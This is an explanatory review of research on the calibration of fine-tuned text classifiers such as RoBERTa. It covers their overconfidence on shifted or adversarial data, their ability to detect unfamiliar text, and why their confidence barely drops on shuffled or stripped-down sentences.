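Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), a different group from the one behind *SPOOF*, also fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, before experimenting with shuffled sentences. Their classifier was right 90.87% of the time, with an average confidence of 98.38%. Its ECE was therefore at least 7.5 points, compared with Desai and Durrett's 1.93.

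The same disagreement appears on other datasets. For Desai and Durrett, the confidence column below gives only the upper limit.

| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desai and Durrett | SNLI | SNLI | 91.2% | at most 93.2% |
| Gupta and colleagues | SNLI | SNLI | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| Desai and Durrett | QQP | QQP | 91.1% | at most 93.4% |
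| Gupta and colleagues | QQP | QQP | 90.7% | 98.9% |
| Desai and Durrett | SNLI | MNLI | 78.8% | at most 82.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | MNLI | MNLI | 87.3% | 98.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | MNLI | MNLI | 85.9% | 96.2% |

Two classifiers trained on MNLI were about 10 and 11 points overconfident on that dataset. Desai and Durrett's classifier, which had never been trained on MNLI, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.62 points there. The difference in training procedure had a larger effect than the move to a new domain.

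Sampling error can't account for this. Desai and Durrett used half of the SNLI development set for testing, and their ECE on the other half was also low, at 1.18 points. A more likely cause is how much each group trained the network. Both used the base version of RoBERTa. Desai and Durrett trained for at most three epochs (passes through the training data) in batches of 32 examples, and used results on the development set to decide whether to stop earlier. Gupta and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of 8. The network's weights change once per batch, so with SNLI's 549,000 training examples, Gupta and colleagues made about 206,000 updates, while Desai and Durrett made at most about 51,500.

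Chen and colleagues tracked RoBERTa and another pretrained model, T5, during training and found how extra updates could produce such a gap. Early in training, accuracy and confidence both rose, but at different speeds, and the ECE fluctuated. Later, accuracy leveled off while confidence kept rising, so the ECE grew. Confidence in wrong answers rose throughout. Guo and colleagues had seen much the same in their image classifier, where test loss rose while the error rate was still falling. If Desai and Durrett's stopping rule used the loss, it would have tended to end training around when overconfidence began to grow.

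This explanation is plausible but unproven, since none of the three groups trained RoBERTa both ways and compared the results. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and weight decay could also matter. Chen and colleagues put each pair of sentences into a template with a blank and trained the model to fill it with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", instead of adding a classification layer. Their reported ECE of 9.50 points on MNLI is slightly too small to be consistent with the 10.3-point gap between their model's accuracy and average confidence, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison much.

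Chen and colleagues call Desai and Durrett's conclusion that pretrained models are calibrated on familiar text "questionable". They argue that the ECE was low only because the models were highly accurate and always highly confident. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that was right 91% of the time and always 98% confident would have an ECE of 7 points, not 1.93. Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa was less confident than that. But their result applies to one way of fine-tuning it and doesn't show that pretrained transformers are calibrated in general.

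The overconfidence probably arises during fine-tuning, since *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at its original task of predicting hidden words. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that one extra epoch of fine-tuning can also considerably change how reliable a generative model's confidence scores are.

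### Harder and easier domains

Chen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on new datasets, including two that are difficult by design. HANS contains inference problems that mislead a classifier relying on shallow rules. ANLI is an adversarial dataset built over several rounds with people and models in the loop. The sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon food reviews and tested on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and posts from Twitter. All the results are for RoBERTa.

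| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | MNLI | 85.9% | 96.2% | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| MNLI | HANS | 54.2% | 95.1% | 97.3% | 92.4% |
| MNLI | ANLI | 29.8% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Amazon | Amazon | 90.9% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| Amazon | Film reviews | 70.3% | 94.3% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| Amazon | Twitter | 56.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% |

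Between MNLI and ANLI, the classifier's accuracy fell by 56 points, but its average confidence fell by only 5. On ANLI, it did worse than random guessing among the three labels and was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Having a person review its least confident answers would have caught fewer errors than reviewing the same number chosen at random. ANLI is an extreme case because adversarial examples are far more misleading than text that merely comes from a different source.

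Temperature scaling corrected the error on MNLI almost completely, from 9.5 points to 0.9, but left an ECE of 45.6 points on ANLI.

A new domain can also be easier than the old one. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset that people helped make difficult, and tested it on two sets of ordinary reviews. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5% on the first set and 87.9% on the second. Average confidence started at 94.6% and rose by only about 3 points, so the ECE fell from 17.1 points to 12.5 and 9.3. The improvement came almost entirely from the higher accuracy. Confidence in wrong answers rose from 88.1% to about 92% on the first set and 90% on the second.

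Many changes of source have little effect on accuracy. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on the telephone conversations in MNLI. Its accuracy was 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The large errors in Desai and Durrett's experiment therefore come partly from their deliberate choice of difficult shifts.

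### Can confidence detect unfamiliar text?

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether low confidence can reveal text unrelated to the task. They trained classifiers on film reviews from the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then gave them text from five other sources: newsgroup posts, image captions, news sentences and two collections of inference problems.

Each classifier had a confidence threshold that 95% of the unfamiliar texts fell below. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary film reviews that also fell below it, and it would be 95% if confidence didn't distinguish the two kinds of text. The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates film reviews from unfamiliar texts. The table shows averages over the five sources.

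| Model | False alarm rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM (an older network that reads word by word) | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Best convolutional network | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT, base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT, large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, large | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The pretrained transformers were much better at this than the older models. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident on those than on film reviews. The length of the posts may be part of the reason. A model that adds up a contribution from every word can reach a wide margin on a long post through many weak associations, much as a ReLU network becomes more confident when its input is scaled up.

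Still, even the best filter, BERT-large, would have to set aside nearly a third of the genuine film reviews to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC but would set aside 43%. The two measures rank the models differently because the AUROC takes every text into account, whereas the false alarm rate depends on the few unfamiliar texts on which the model is most confident. On image captions, RoBERTa's AUROC was 89% but its false alarm rate was 61%, compared with 22% for BERT-base. RoBERTa must have been nearly certain about some of the captions, which pushes the threshold above its confidence on many film reviews.

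Confidence on irrelevant text can still be very high. Chen and colleagues gave sentences from novels to a RoBERTa trained on the same film reviews. Its confidence averaged 94.9% on the novels and 98.3% on the reviews. When they instead trained RoBERTa to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics, its confidence dropped more, from 90.2% on the questions to 72.2% on the novels.

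## How confident are text classifiers on shuffled or stripped-down sentences?

Researchers have tested classifiers on garbled English as well as on sentences that are well formed but irrelevant, such as lines from a novel given to a classifier of film reviews. When they shuffle the words of a sentence or delete most of them, the classifier's confidence hardly falls. In the best-known experiment, shuffling lowered confidence by an average of two percentage points on five datasets, whereas the 1/K standard would require it to fall to 50% on all of them.

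Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. Pham, Bui and colleagues (*Out of Order*, 2020) shuffled one sentence in each example and measured how often the classifier's answer changed and how confident it remained. Gupta and colleagues, whose RoBERTa model was very overconfident on ordinary SNLI sentences, tested shuffling and eight other ways of making text meaningless. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (*UnNatural Language Inference*, 2021) shuffled each pair of sentences 100 times. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, 2018) deleted words one at a time as long as the classifier's answer stayed the same.

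The experiments measured confidence on different selections of examples, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | Classifiers | Alteration | Examples behind the confidence figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pham and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Shuffling one sentence | Those classified correctly before shuffling |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mainly RoBERTa | Nine alterations, usually of one sentence | All |
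| Sinha and colleagues | Three transformers, three older networks | Shuffling both sentences | Shuffled versions that got the correct label |
| Feng and colleagues | Three older networks | Deleting words | Fragments that kept the original answer |

### How far does confidence fall?

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT) on six two-class tasks from GLUE, then the standard set of test tasks for language models. For each classifier, they kept only examples it had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class. They then randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, leaving the final punctuation mark in place. If an example had two texts, they left the other unchanged.

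The table covers five of the six tasks. Agreement is the share of predictions that stay the same after the alteration. The percentages are averages over the three models and ten random shuffles, and the number of examples is for RoBERTa.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Agreement | Confidence, original | Confidence, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | Does a passage entail a sentence? | 144 | 75.69% | 81% | 80% |
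| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 25,366 | 83.19% | 98% | 96% |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 202 | 83.89% | 91% | 89% |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 804 | 84.04% | 99% | 96% |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 5,000 | 89.42% | 98% | 96% |

RTE and MRPC supplied so few examples that little depends on their exact figures, but the large datasets show the same pattern.

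A fall of two or three percentage points reflects a larger change in the margin when confidence starts near 100%. If confidence in a single review falls from 99% to 96%, the margin falls from 4.6 to 3.2. A threshold might therefore still separate some shuffled reviews from genuine ones, even though confidence on shuffled reviews is far from the 1/K standard.

Gupta and colleagues tested such a threshold on examples of all nine of their alterations. They applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa and chose a threshold meant to lower accuracy on genuine text by at most about 3 points. It caught 58% of the meaningless examples on MNLI, 36% on SST-2 and 29% on QQP. Confidence is therefore somewhat informative about whether a text is meaningless, but a filter based on it would miss many meaningless inputs.

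Their average confidence figures show why. They shuffled more strictly than Pham and colleagues, reshuffling until no two words that had been neighbours were still side by side, and included examples that RoBERTa had misclassified.

| Dataset | Confidence, original | Confidence, shuffled | Confidence, all nine alterations | Agreement, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 98.27% | 94.94% | 94.63% | 79.4% |
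| SNLI | 98.38% | 92.53% | 92.46% | 81.1% |
| QQP | 98.89% | 98.77% | 98.78% | 88.4% |
| MRPC | 98.40% | 97.67% | 97.77% | 80.4% |
| SST-2 | 99.75% | 99.17% | 99.13% | 84.8% |

Shuffling lowered RoBERTa's confidence by almost 6 points on SNLI but by only about a tenth of a point on QQP, so the two-point drop does not hold for every dataset.

On the three datasets that both groups used, agreement was similar but confidence differed. The largest difference in confidence was on MRPC, where the average on intact sentences was 91% in one experiment and 98.4% in the other. Part of that difference may come from averaging over three models instead of using RoBERTa alone. Differences in training may also contribute, and may explain why Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa was more confident on SNLI than Desai and Durrett's.

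Larger models were no better. RoBERTa-large was 94.0% confident on shuffled MNLI examples, within one percentage point of the base version. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa-large kept about as many of its answers after shuffling as the three smaller models did on average.

### The exception is a test of grammar

On CoLA, the sixth of the GLUE tasks, shuffling changed about half the answers but raised average confidence from 93% to 95%. The classifiers called nearly all the shuffled sentences grammatically unacceptable. Half of the sentences had been unacceptable before shuffling, so 50.69% of the answers stayed the same.

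Those answers were almost always right, so high confidence is reasonable here. The RoBERTa classifier labeled "Medea denied poisoning the phoenix" acceptable with 99% confidence and "Medea the poisoning phoenix denied" unacceptable with 95% confidence. Another shuffle, "poisoning the phoenix denied Medea", is odd but arguably grammatical, and the classifier labeled it acceptable with only 53% confidence.

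So the same pretrained models can detect scrambled word order when their fine-tuning task depends on it. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found a similar contrast for scrambled letters when it compared an ordinary BERT with two versions trained on words with scrambled letters. The average GLUE score was 0.712 for the ordinary model and 0.675 and 0.694 for the other two, a small drop, but the CoLA score fell from 0.195 to 0.106 and 0.072. However, the ordinary model was already poor at CoLA, so it had little ability to lose.

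### How often does the answer survive?

Pham and colleagues convert agreement into a word-order sensitivity score, which measures how far accuracy falls towards chance on examples that the classifier originally got right:

sensitivity = (100 − agreement) ÷ (100 − chance)

Chance accuracy is 50% for two balanced classes. A score of 0 means that shuffling never changes the answer, and 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. On QQP, for example, agreement of 83.19% gives a score of (100 − 83.19) ÷ 50, or 0.34.

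They also shuffled groups of two or three neighbouring words, keeping the order within each group. In another test, they swapped just two nouns, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

| Dataset | Sensitivity, single words | Sensitivity, groups of three | Agreement, two nouns swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoLA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 71.75% |
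| RTE | 0.49 | 0.30 | 85.86% |
| QQP | 0.34 | 0.22 | 86.90% |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.21 | 96.51% |
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 97.78% |
| QNLI | 0.21 | 0.09 | 94.31% |

The noun swap leaves a mostly grammatical sentence that often means something else, but average confidence never fell by more than two points. How bad this is depends on the task. Swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether the review is favourable, so 97.78% agreement on SST-2 may be appropriate. After the swap, two questions that meant the same thing usually no longer do, so the 86.90% agreement on QQP is harder to justify.

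When classes are balanced, a classifier that guesses on shuffled text and one that always gives the same answer both get a sensitivity score of 1, so the score can't distinguish them. The CoLA classifier scores 0.99 because it gives the same answer for nearly every shuffled sentence, and that answer is correct.

Agreement also combines two classes for which an unchanged answer means different things. If two questions differ in meaning, "not duplicate" is still a defensible answer after one of them is shuffled. It is more suspicious when a classifier still labels a pair "duplicate" after the shuffle. Even if every "not duplicate" answer stayed the same, at least 66% of the "duplicate" answers must also have stayed the same to produce agreement of 83.19%. By the same reasoning, at least 51% of the entailment answers on RTE and at least 79% of the positive answers on QNLI were unchanged.

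RoBERTa kept the same label through all five shuffles for 71% of the QNLI passages that answered the question. The overall share was 79.6%, which implies about 88% for those that did not answer it.

Sentences within a dataset also differ in how sensitive they are to shuffling. On RTE, RoBERTa's average agreement was about 81%, and 62.5% of the examples kept the correct label through all five shuffles. If every example had the same 81% chance each time, only about 34% would have done so. Some examples must therefore keep the correct label under almost any shuffle, while others lose it easily.

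Sinha and colleagues made 100 shuffled versions of each example, which let them study this more closely. They trained the classifiers on MNLI and shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis so that no word stayed in its original position. They left out examples with very short sentences, which removed about a third of one MNLI test set.

In the study's main result, RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MNLI examples. Its accuracy with the words in their normal order was 90.6%. The 98.7% figure is a weak result on its own, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random each time would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, and so would score about 100%. The researchers note that the measure approaches its maximum as the number of shuffles grows.

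Other figures from the same experiment are better evidence. RoBERTa-large still gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions of examples it had originally classified correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing. The figure was similar, at 72.6%, for a RoBERTa-large trained and tested on Chinese sentence pairs. More than a tenth of MNLI examples kept the correct label in all 100 shuffled versions.

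The 70.7% is lower than the 79.4% agreement that Gupta and colleagues found for the smaller RoBERTa on MNLI. Shuffling both sentences instead of one probably explains some of the difference, since Sinha and colleagues found that fewer answers changed when they shuffled only the hypothesis.

### Confidence when the answer changes

Classifiers can stay confident even when the altered text no longer supports the answer, as Gupta and colleagues found with nine more destructive alterations. Four rearrange or copy words, and four others use an estimate of how much each word contributes to the answer. The last uses a crude translation program, trained on examples with a single label, to generate a new hypothesis from the premise. Crowd workers judged between 80% and 100% of the altered sentences incomprehensible, depending on the alteration.

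The results below are for RoBERTa on MNLI. For the two alterations marked with an asterisk, the agreement column gives the share of pairs labelled "entailment", because the new hypothesis contains only words from the premise.

| Change to the hypothesis | Agreement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabetical order | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reverse order | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Random order | 79.4% | 94.9% |
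| The premise's words in alphabetical order* | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| Less important half deleted | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Less important half replaced with random words | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| Less important half replaced with an important word | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| A single important word from the premise* | 80.4% | 94.9% |
| Output of the translation program | 57.0% | 95.1% |

Agreement varies widely, but confidence is above 90% in every row. With the translation program, RoBERTa changed its answer in 43% of cases. For overall confidence to average 95.1%, its confidence in the changed answers must have averaged at least 88%, even if it was 100% confident in every answer it kept. The same calculation gives at least 81% for the row with 49.7% agreement, so the classifier often switched from one confident answer to another.

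Some other models were less confident than the averages suggest. When the less important half of the hypothesis was removed, BERT-base was 79.2% confident and BERT-large 93.4%. When that half was replaced with an important word instead, BERT-base was 92.7% confident and BERT-large 79.0%. The low values follow no obvious pattern, and all are still more than twice the 33% of an even guess.

### Are older networks less confident?

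Sinha and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each classifier spread its probability. With three classes, entropy is 1.10 when each gets a third of the probability and zero when one class gets all of it. A split of 98%, 1% and 1% gives 0.11.

Transformers made confident, low-entropy predictions on shuffled examples from MNLI and SNLI. BART, a transformer pretrained to repair damaged text, had the most extreme probabilities. Three older networks, two recurrent and one convolutional, were less overconfident, even though they kept more of their correct answers on MNLI after shuffling. The recurrent network InferSent kept 84.2%, compared with 70.7% for RoBERTa-large. Lower confidence on shuffled text therefore doesn't imply that a network is more sensitive to word order.

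The older networks were also much less accurate on intact MNLI sentences, at 63% to 68%, and may have been less confident in general. Lower accuracy can't fully explain their higher entropy, because DistilBERT was about 10 points less accurate than RoBERTa-large but had similarly low entropy. The entropy figures cover only shuffled examples that got the correct label, which probably makes all the classifiers look somewhat more confident than they were on shuffled text overall.

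### Reducing a sentence to a word or two

Feng and colleagues started from a common way of explaining a classifier's answer. It scores each word by how much the probability of that answer falls without it:

importance of a word = probability with the full sentence − probability with the word deleted

The researchers used a method called input reduction. They deleted the least important word, rather than highlighting the most important ones, then recalculated the scores and repeated the process until the next deletion would have changed the answer. They estimated the scores from the network's gradients to save computation, and followed up to five promising sequences of deletions at once to find shorter fragments.

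The researchers tested three tasks with networks from before the transformer era. They reduced the hypothesis in SNLI, the question in SQuAD, where a network finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and the question about a photograph in VQA. The fragments averaged 1.50 words on SNLI, 2.27 on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA.

Confidence fell slightly on SNLI and SQuAD and rose on VQA. The researchers plotted confidence distributions instead of reporting averages, so the exact size of these changes is hard to state. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

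In a longer example, a paragraph says where two American football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The network was 90% confident in the first word of its answer and 89% in the last. Input reduction first deleted "Broncos", the only word that identified the team. The question then had no definite answer, but the two confidences were 92% and 88%. They were still 93% and 90% when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" They dropped to 40% and 50% only after the next deletion, which left "did practice Super?"

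Confidence can therefore fall sharply for particular fragments even when the overall distribution barely changes. When an SNLI hypothesis about two men dancing in the street was cut to "dancing", the model's confidence fell from 97.7% to 70.6%. It still predicted "contradiction", although the premise describes a man and a woman dancing.

Input reduction is a search, like the one behind the fooling images. It deletes the words whose removal least reduces the probability of the original answer, and it rejects any deletion that changes the answer, so agreement is 100% by design. The experiment shows that a sentence usually contains a tiny fragment that gets the same confident answer, but it doesn't measure confidence on a fragment chosen at random, such as a question a user submitted before finishing it.

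Most of the fragments got the same answer from a second network, as many of the fooling images did. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI examples from each of the three classes to Decomposable Attention, one of the older models in Desai and Durrett's calibration experiment. Its answer matched the first network's 81.3% of the time.

It is less clear whether input reduction leaves equally meaningless fragments with fine-tuned transformers. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applied the method to a BERT classifier that judges a review's sentiment towards a particular thing, such as the food in a restaurant. In most of the examples the paper discusses, the remaining words made sense as an explanation of the prediction. However, the procedure never deleted the words naming that thing, and a few examples are weak evidence about the average.

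### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that shuffled text often remains usable, but the results below measure accuracy, not confidence. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) tested three BERT classifiers that look for signs of depression in posts. It changed the order of whole sentences, which is milder than shuffling words. One classifier's accuracy hardly changed, while the other two became less accurate.

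*Word Form Matters* (2025) notes that the earlier work on BERT and its relatives does not extend to large language models that generate text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested such models on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When given written-out reasoning with its words in random order, the models gave the correct final answer 62% to 90% of the time. When random words with the same overall frequencies replaced the original ones, accuracy fell to between 0% and 2.7%. Shuffling the smaller fragments into which the models split words lowered accuracy almost as much, to 1.3% and 3.3% for two of the models.

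## Why does shuffling the words barely lower confidence?

Shuffling a sentence keeps all its words, and for many tasks the words alone are enough evidence for a confident answer. Ordinary training does little to make a classifier rely on word order, because the classifier can do well on most of these tasks without using it much. Shuffling can still reduce the margin between the top class's score and the others, but a wide margin can shrink considerably before softmax confidence falls by more than a few points.

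This explanation is incomplete. Fine-tuned transformers do use some word order, and shuffling sometimes makes them switch from one confident answer to another.

### One word can decide a film review

A RoBERTa classifier labelled the review "the film's performances are thrilling" positive, with a confidence that rounds to 100%. It did the same when the words were shuffled to "'s thrilling are the performances film", where "thrilling" is still a favourable word.

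Pham and colleagues measured how common this is with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to an answer by hiding random selections of words and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. It gives each word a score between −1 and 1, positive if the word supports the predicted label and negative if it counts against it. They took the 523 SST-2 reviews that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions and found the highest-scoring word in each review.

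A dictionary of positive and negative words contained 300 of these key words. All 174 reviews with a positive key word were positive, and 119 of the 126 reviews with a negative key word were negative. The researchers estimate that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 reviews.

That estimate seems to assume that the pattern also holds for key words missing from the dictionary. In the experiment, 293 of the 804 reviews (36%) directly confirm the pattern. A larger dictionary covered 413 of the key words, but their polarity matched the label less often (89% of the time).

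The method also makes a match more likely, because LIME's top word is the one that most supports the label the classifier predicted, and all of these predictions were correct. If a negative review contains both "thrilling" and "dull", LIME will probably pick "dull", but a reader who didn't know the label couldn't tell which word to use. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier relies on words with an obvious polarity, but weaker evidence that one word would be enough for someone who had to choose it without knowing the label.

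Pham and colleagues also compared LIME scores, which estimate each word's contribution to the prediction, before and after shuffling 100 examples from each of the six tasks. The average size of the scores fell by 0.036 on CoLA, the grammar task, and by 0.019 on RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 on the other four tasks. Larger changes were possible because a transformer takes each word's context into account, so shuffling could have altered every word's contribution. However, the researchers used only examples that had kept the correct label through all five shuffles, and the scores were least likely to change on these examples.

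### Matching words across two texts

Words that appear in both a question and a passage are a useful clue to whether the passage answers the question, though a single word can't show this. In one QNLI example, the question asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions, and the passage says that "Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964". RoBERTa was almost 100% confident that the passage answered the question. Its confidence was 96% and 97% on two shuffled versions of the question, and 99% on a version that asked how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions.

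Pham and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that match such words. A transformer passes information between words through attention heads. For each word, a head assigns a weight to every other word and takes more information from those with higher weights. The base version of RoBERTa has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

For 1,453 of the 2,500 QNLI passages that answered the question, the researchers found an attention head whose three strongest links between question and passage joined identical or nearly identical words, such as "manage" and "managed". These heads made such links whether or not the question was shuffled. Fifteen heads accounted for all 1,453 cases, and three of them for 87%. The same three heads did most of the matching in the classifiers for QQP, RTE and MRPC. All four classifiers started from the same pretrained RoBERTa, so these heads probably learned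 to match words before fine-tuning.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers switched off all 15 and ran the classifier on 5,000 examples it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.54%, but only to 96.96% when they switched off 15 random heads instead.

This is causal evidence that the word-matching heads help to produce the answers, but it bears on shuffling only indirectly, because the test used intact questions and measured accuracy, not confidence. The comparison with random heads may also exaggerate the importance of word matching. Nine of the 15 word-matching heads are in the first three layers, compared with an average of about four in a random selection. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so removing early heads might do more damage whatever their function.

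Without the heads, the classifier wrongly answered "yes" more often than it wrongly answered "no". Its accuracy on passages that answered the question fell only to about 91%. In a sample with equal numbers of passages that did and did not answer the question, accuracy fell to 77.91%, which implies roughly 65% on those that did not. This is unexpected if the heads only supply evidence that a passage answers the question, because removing them should then have produced more "no" answers. The heads may be just as important for detecting that words don't match.

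### Training gives little reason to use order

The classifiers are not trained on shuffled sentences, so the training loss does not directly lower confidence on them. Training could still make a classifier sensitive to word order if the task required it. Two experiments tested this by removing word order from different stages of training.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained RoBERTa only on shuffled examples and tested it on normal ones. On MNLI, it reached about 97% of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves. On SST-2, its accuracy was 91.97%, compared with 94.04% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, RoBERTa had been pretrained on a large amount of normal text and could have learned about word order from it.

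Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, did the reverse. They pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within each sentence, then fine-tuned it on normal examples. They also pretrained three networks for comparison or left them untrained:

- One network read normal text but had no information about the position of each word.
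- Another read words drawn at random according to their overall frequency, so that its "sentences" had no common subject.
- The last had random weights and no pretraining.

The table shows each network's accuracy after fine-tuning. PAWS is a paraphrase dataset designed so that classifying its sentence pairs requires using word order. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words, whether or not they mean the same thing.

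| Pretraining | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | PAWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal text | 93.8% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no positions | 83.2% | 77.6% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Random words | 83.2% | 66.9% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| None | 82.0% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, pretraining on shuffled sentences lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points, while pretraining on random words lowered them by 18. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from learning which words occur together in a sentence rather than from learning their order.

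Both experiments changed the training and measured the effect, so they are causal evidence that a classifier can do nearly as well on these tasks when one stage of training lacks normal word order. They don't show that it could do so if both stages lacked it, and neither measured confidence on shuffled text.

In a third experiment, Pham and colleagues made word order more important in training. They took many sentences, swapped two random words in each, and fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish the altered sentences from real ones. It reached about 95% accuracy. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the network on the usual tasks. The table shows how many of its correct answers stayed the same after the words were shuffled.

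| Dataset | Agreement, ordinary RoBERTa | Agreement, with extra training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 80.8% | 64.0% |
| MRPC | 83.9% | 72.9% |
| SST-2 | 84.3% | 77.0% |
| QQP | 87.7% | 77.1% |
| QNLI | 91.1% | 82.4% |

So transformers can learn to depend more on word order. But on intact sentences, average accuracy rose by only one point on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other four tasks. Because the extra sensitivity barely improves accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning does little to encourage it.

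### Do other kinds of network behave differently?

Gupta and colleagues compared eleven models on MNLI, using all nine of their methods for making text meaningless. The models' pretraining differed widely. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in hidden words, and ALBERT was also trained to judge whether two passages were in the right order. ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another model had replaced, and BART to restore damaged and rearranged text. Two of the eleven were versions of ESIM, an older network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and one of these had no pretraining on sentences.

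Across the nine alterations, the models kept 67% to 76% of their original answers on average, about twice the 33% expected by chance. For the alterations that mainly rearrange words, the range was 74% to 83%, with the ESIM without sentence pretraining lowest.

This comparison is correlational, because the models differed in design, size and pretraining data. Still, it makes a single pretraining method or the transformer design an unlikely cause. All eleven models learned the task from MNLI, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the models had picked up misleading regularities in the training data. Models with similar agreement can still differ in confidence. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, older networks were less confident on shuffled text than transformers were.

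### Softmax hides some of the change

Suppose a two-class review classifier computes its margin by adding a score for each word and a score for word order. In a hypothetical review, "thrilling" adds 2.5, the other words together add 0.5 and word order adds 1, for a margin of 4. If shuffling removes the contribution of word order, the margin falls by a quarter, to 3, but confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.95.

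The wider the margin, the more softmax hides:

| Original margin | Original confidence | After losing a quarter of the margin | After losing half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |

A classifier with a margin of 12 could lose half of it and still be 99.8% confident. This only requires wide margins on ordinary sentences, and fine-tuning tends to widen them. The ReLU theorem, in contrast, requires the input to move far from the training data.

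Pham and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues report average confidences, not logits, so one can only infer how much the margins changed. Their results do fit this account's prediction that more confident classifiers should lose less confidence. On the three datasets both groups used, Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa was more confident before shuffling and lost less confidence afterwards. The temperature they fitted to correct its overconfidence was 3.21, which means its margins were about three times too wide. The two groups selected and shuffled their examples differently, so saturation may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

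Saturation can't be the main reason confidence fell so little on RTE, although the RTE sample was small. Average confidence there was only 81% before shuffling, low enough that a smaller margin would noticeably reduce it. If a single example with 81% confidence lost a quarter of its margin, its confidence would fall to 75%. The average on RTE fell by just one point, to 80%, even though shuffling changed about 24% of the answers.

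### Confident changes of answer

Average confidence can also stay high because shuffling reverses many margins instead of shrinking them. If a margin of 4 for "positive" becomes a margin of 4 for "negative", the answer changes but confidence is still 0.98.

Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa often switched from one confident answer to another on altered MNLI examples. Their SST-2 results show how far the margins can move. Shuffling the words changed 15.2% of the answers, yet average confidence on the shuffled reviews was 99.17%. Even if the model was 100% confident in every unchanged answer, its confidence in the changed ones must have averaged at least 94.5%, which requires an average margin of at least 2.8 in favour of the new label. These margins had all originally favoured the other label, so they must have moved by more than 2.8 on average.

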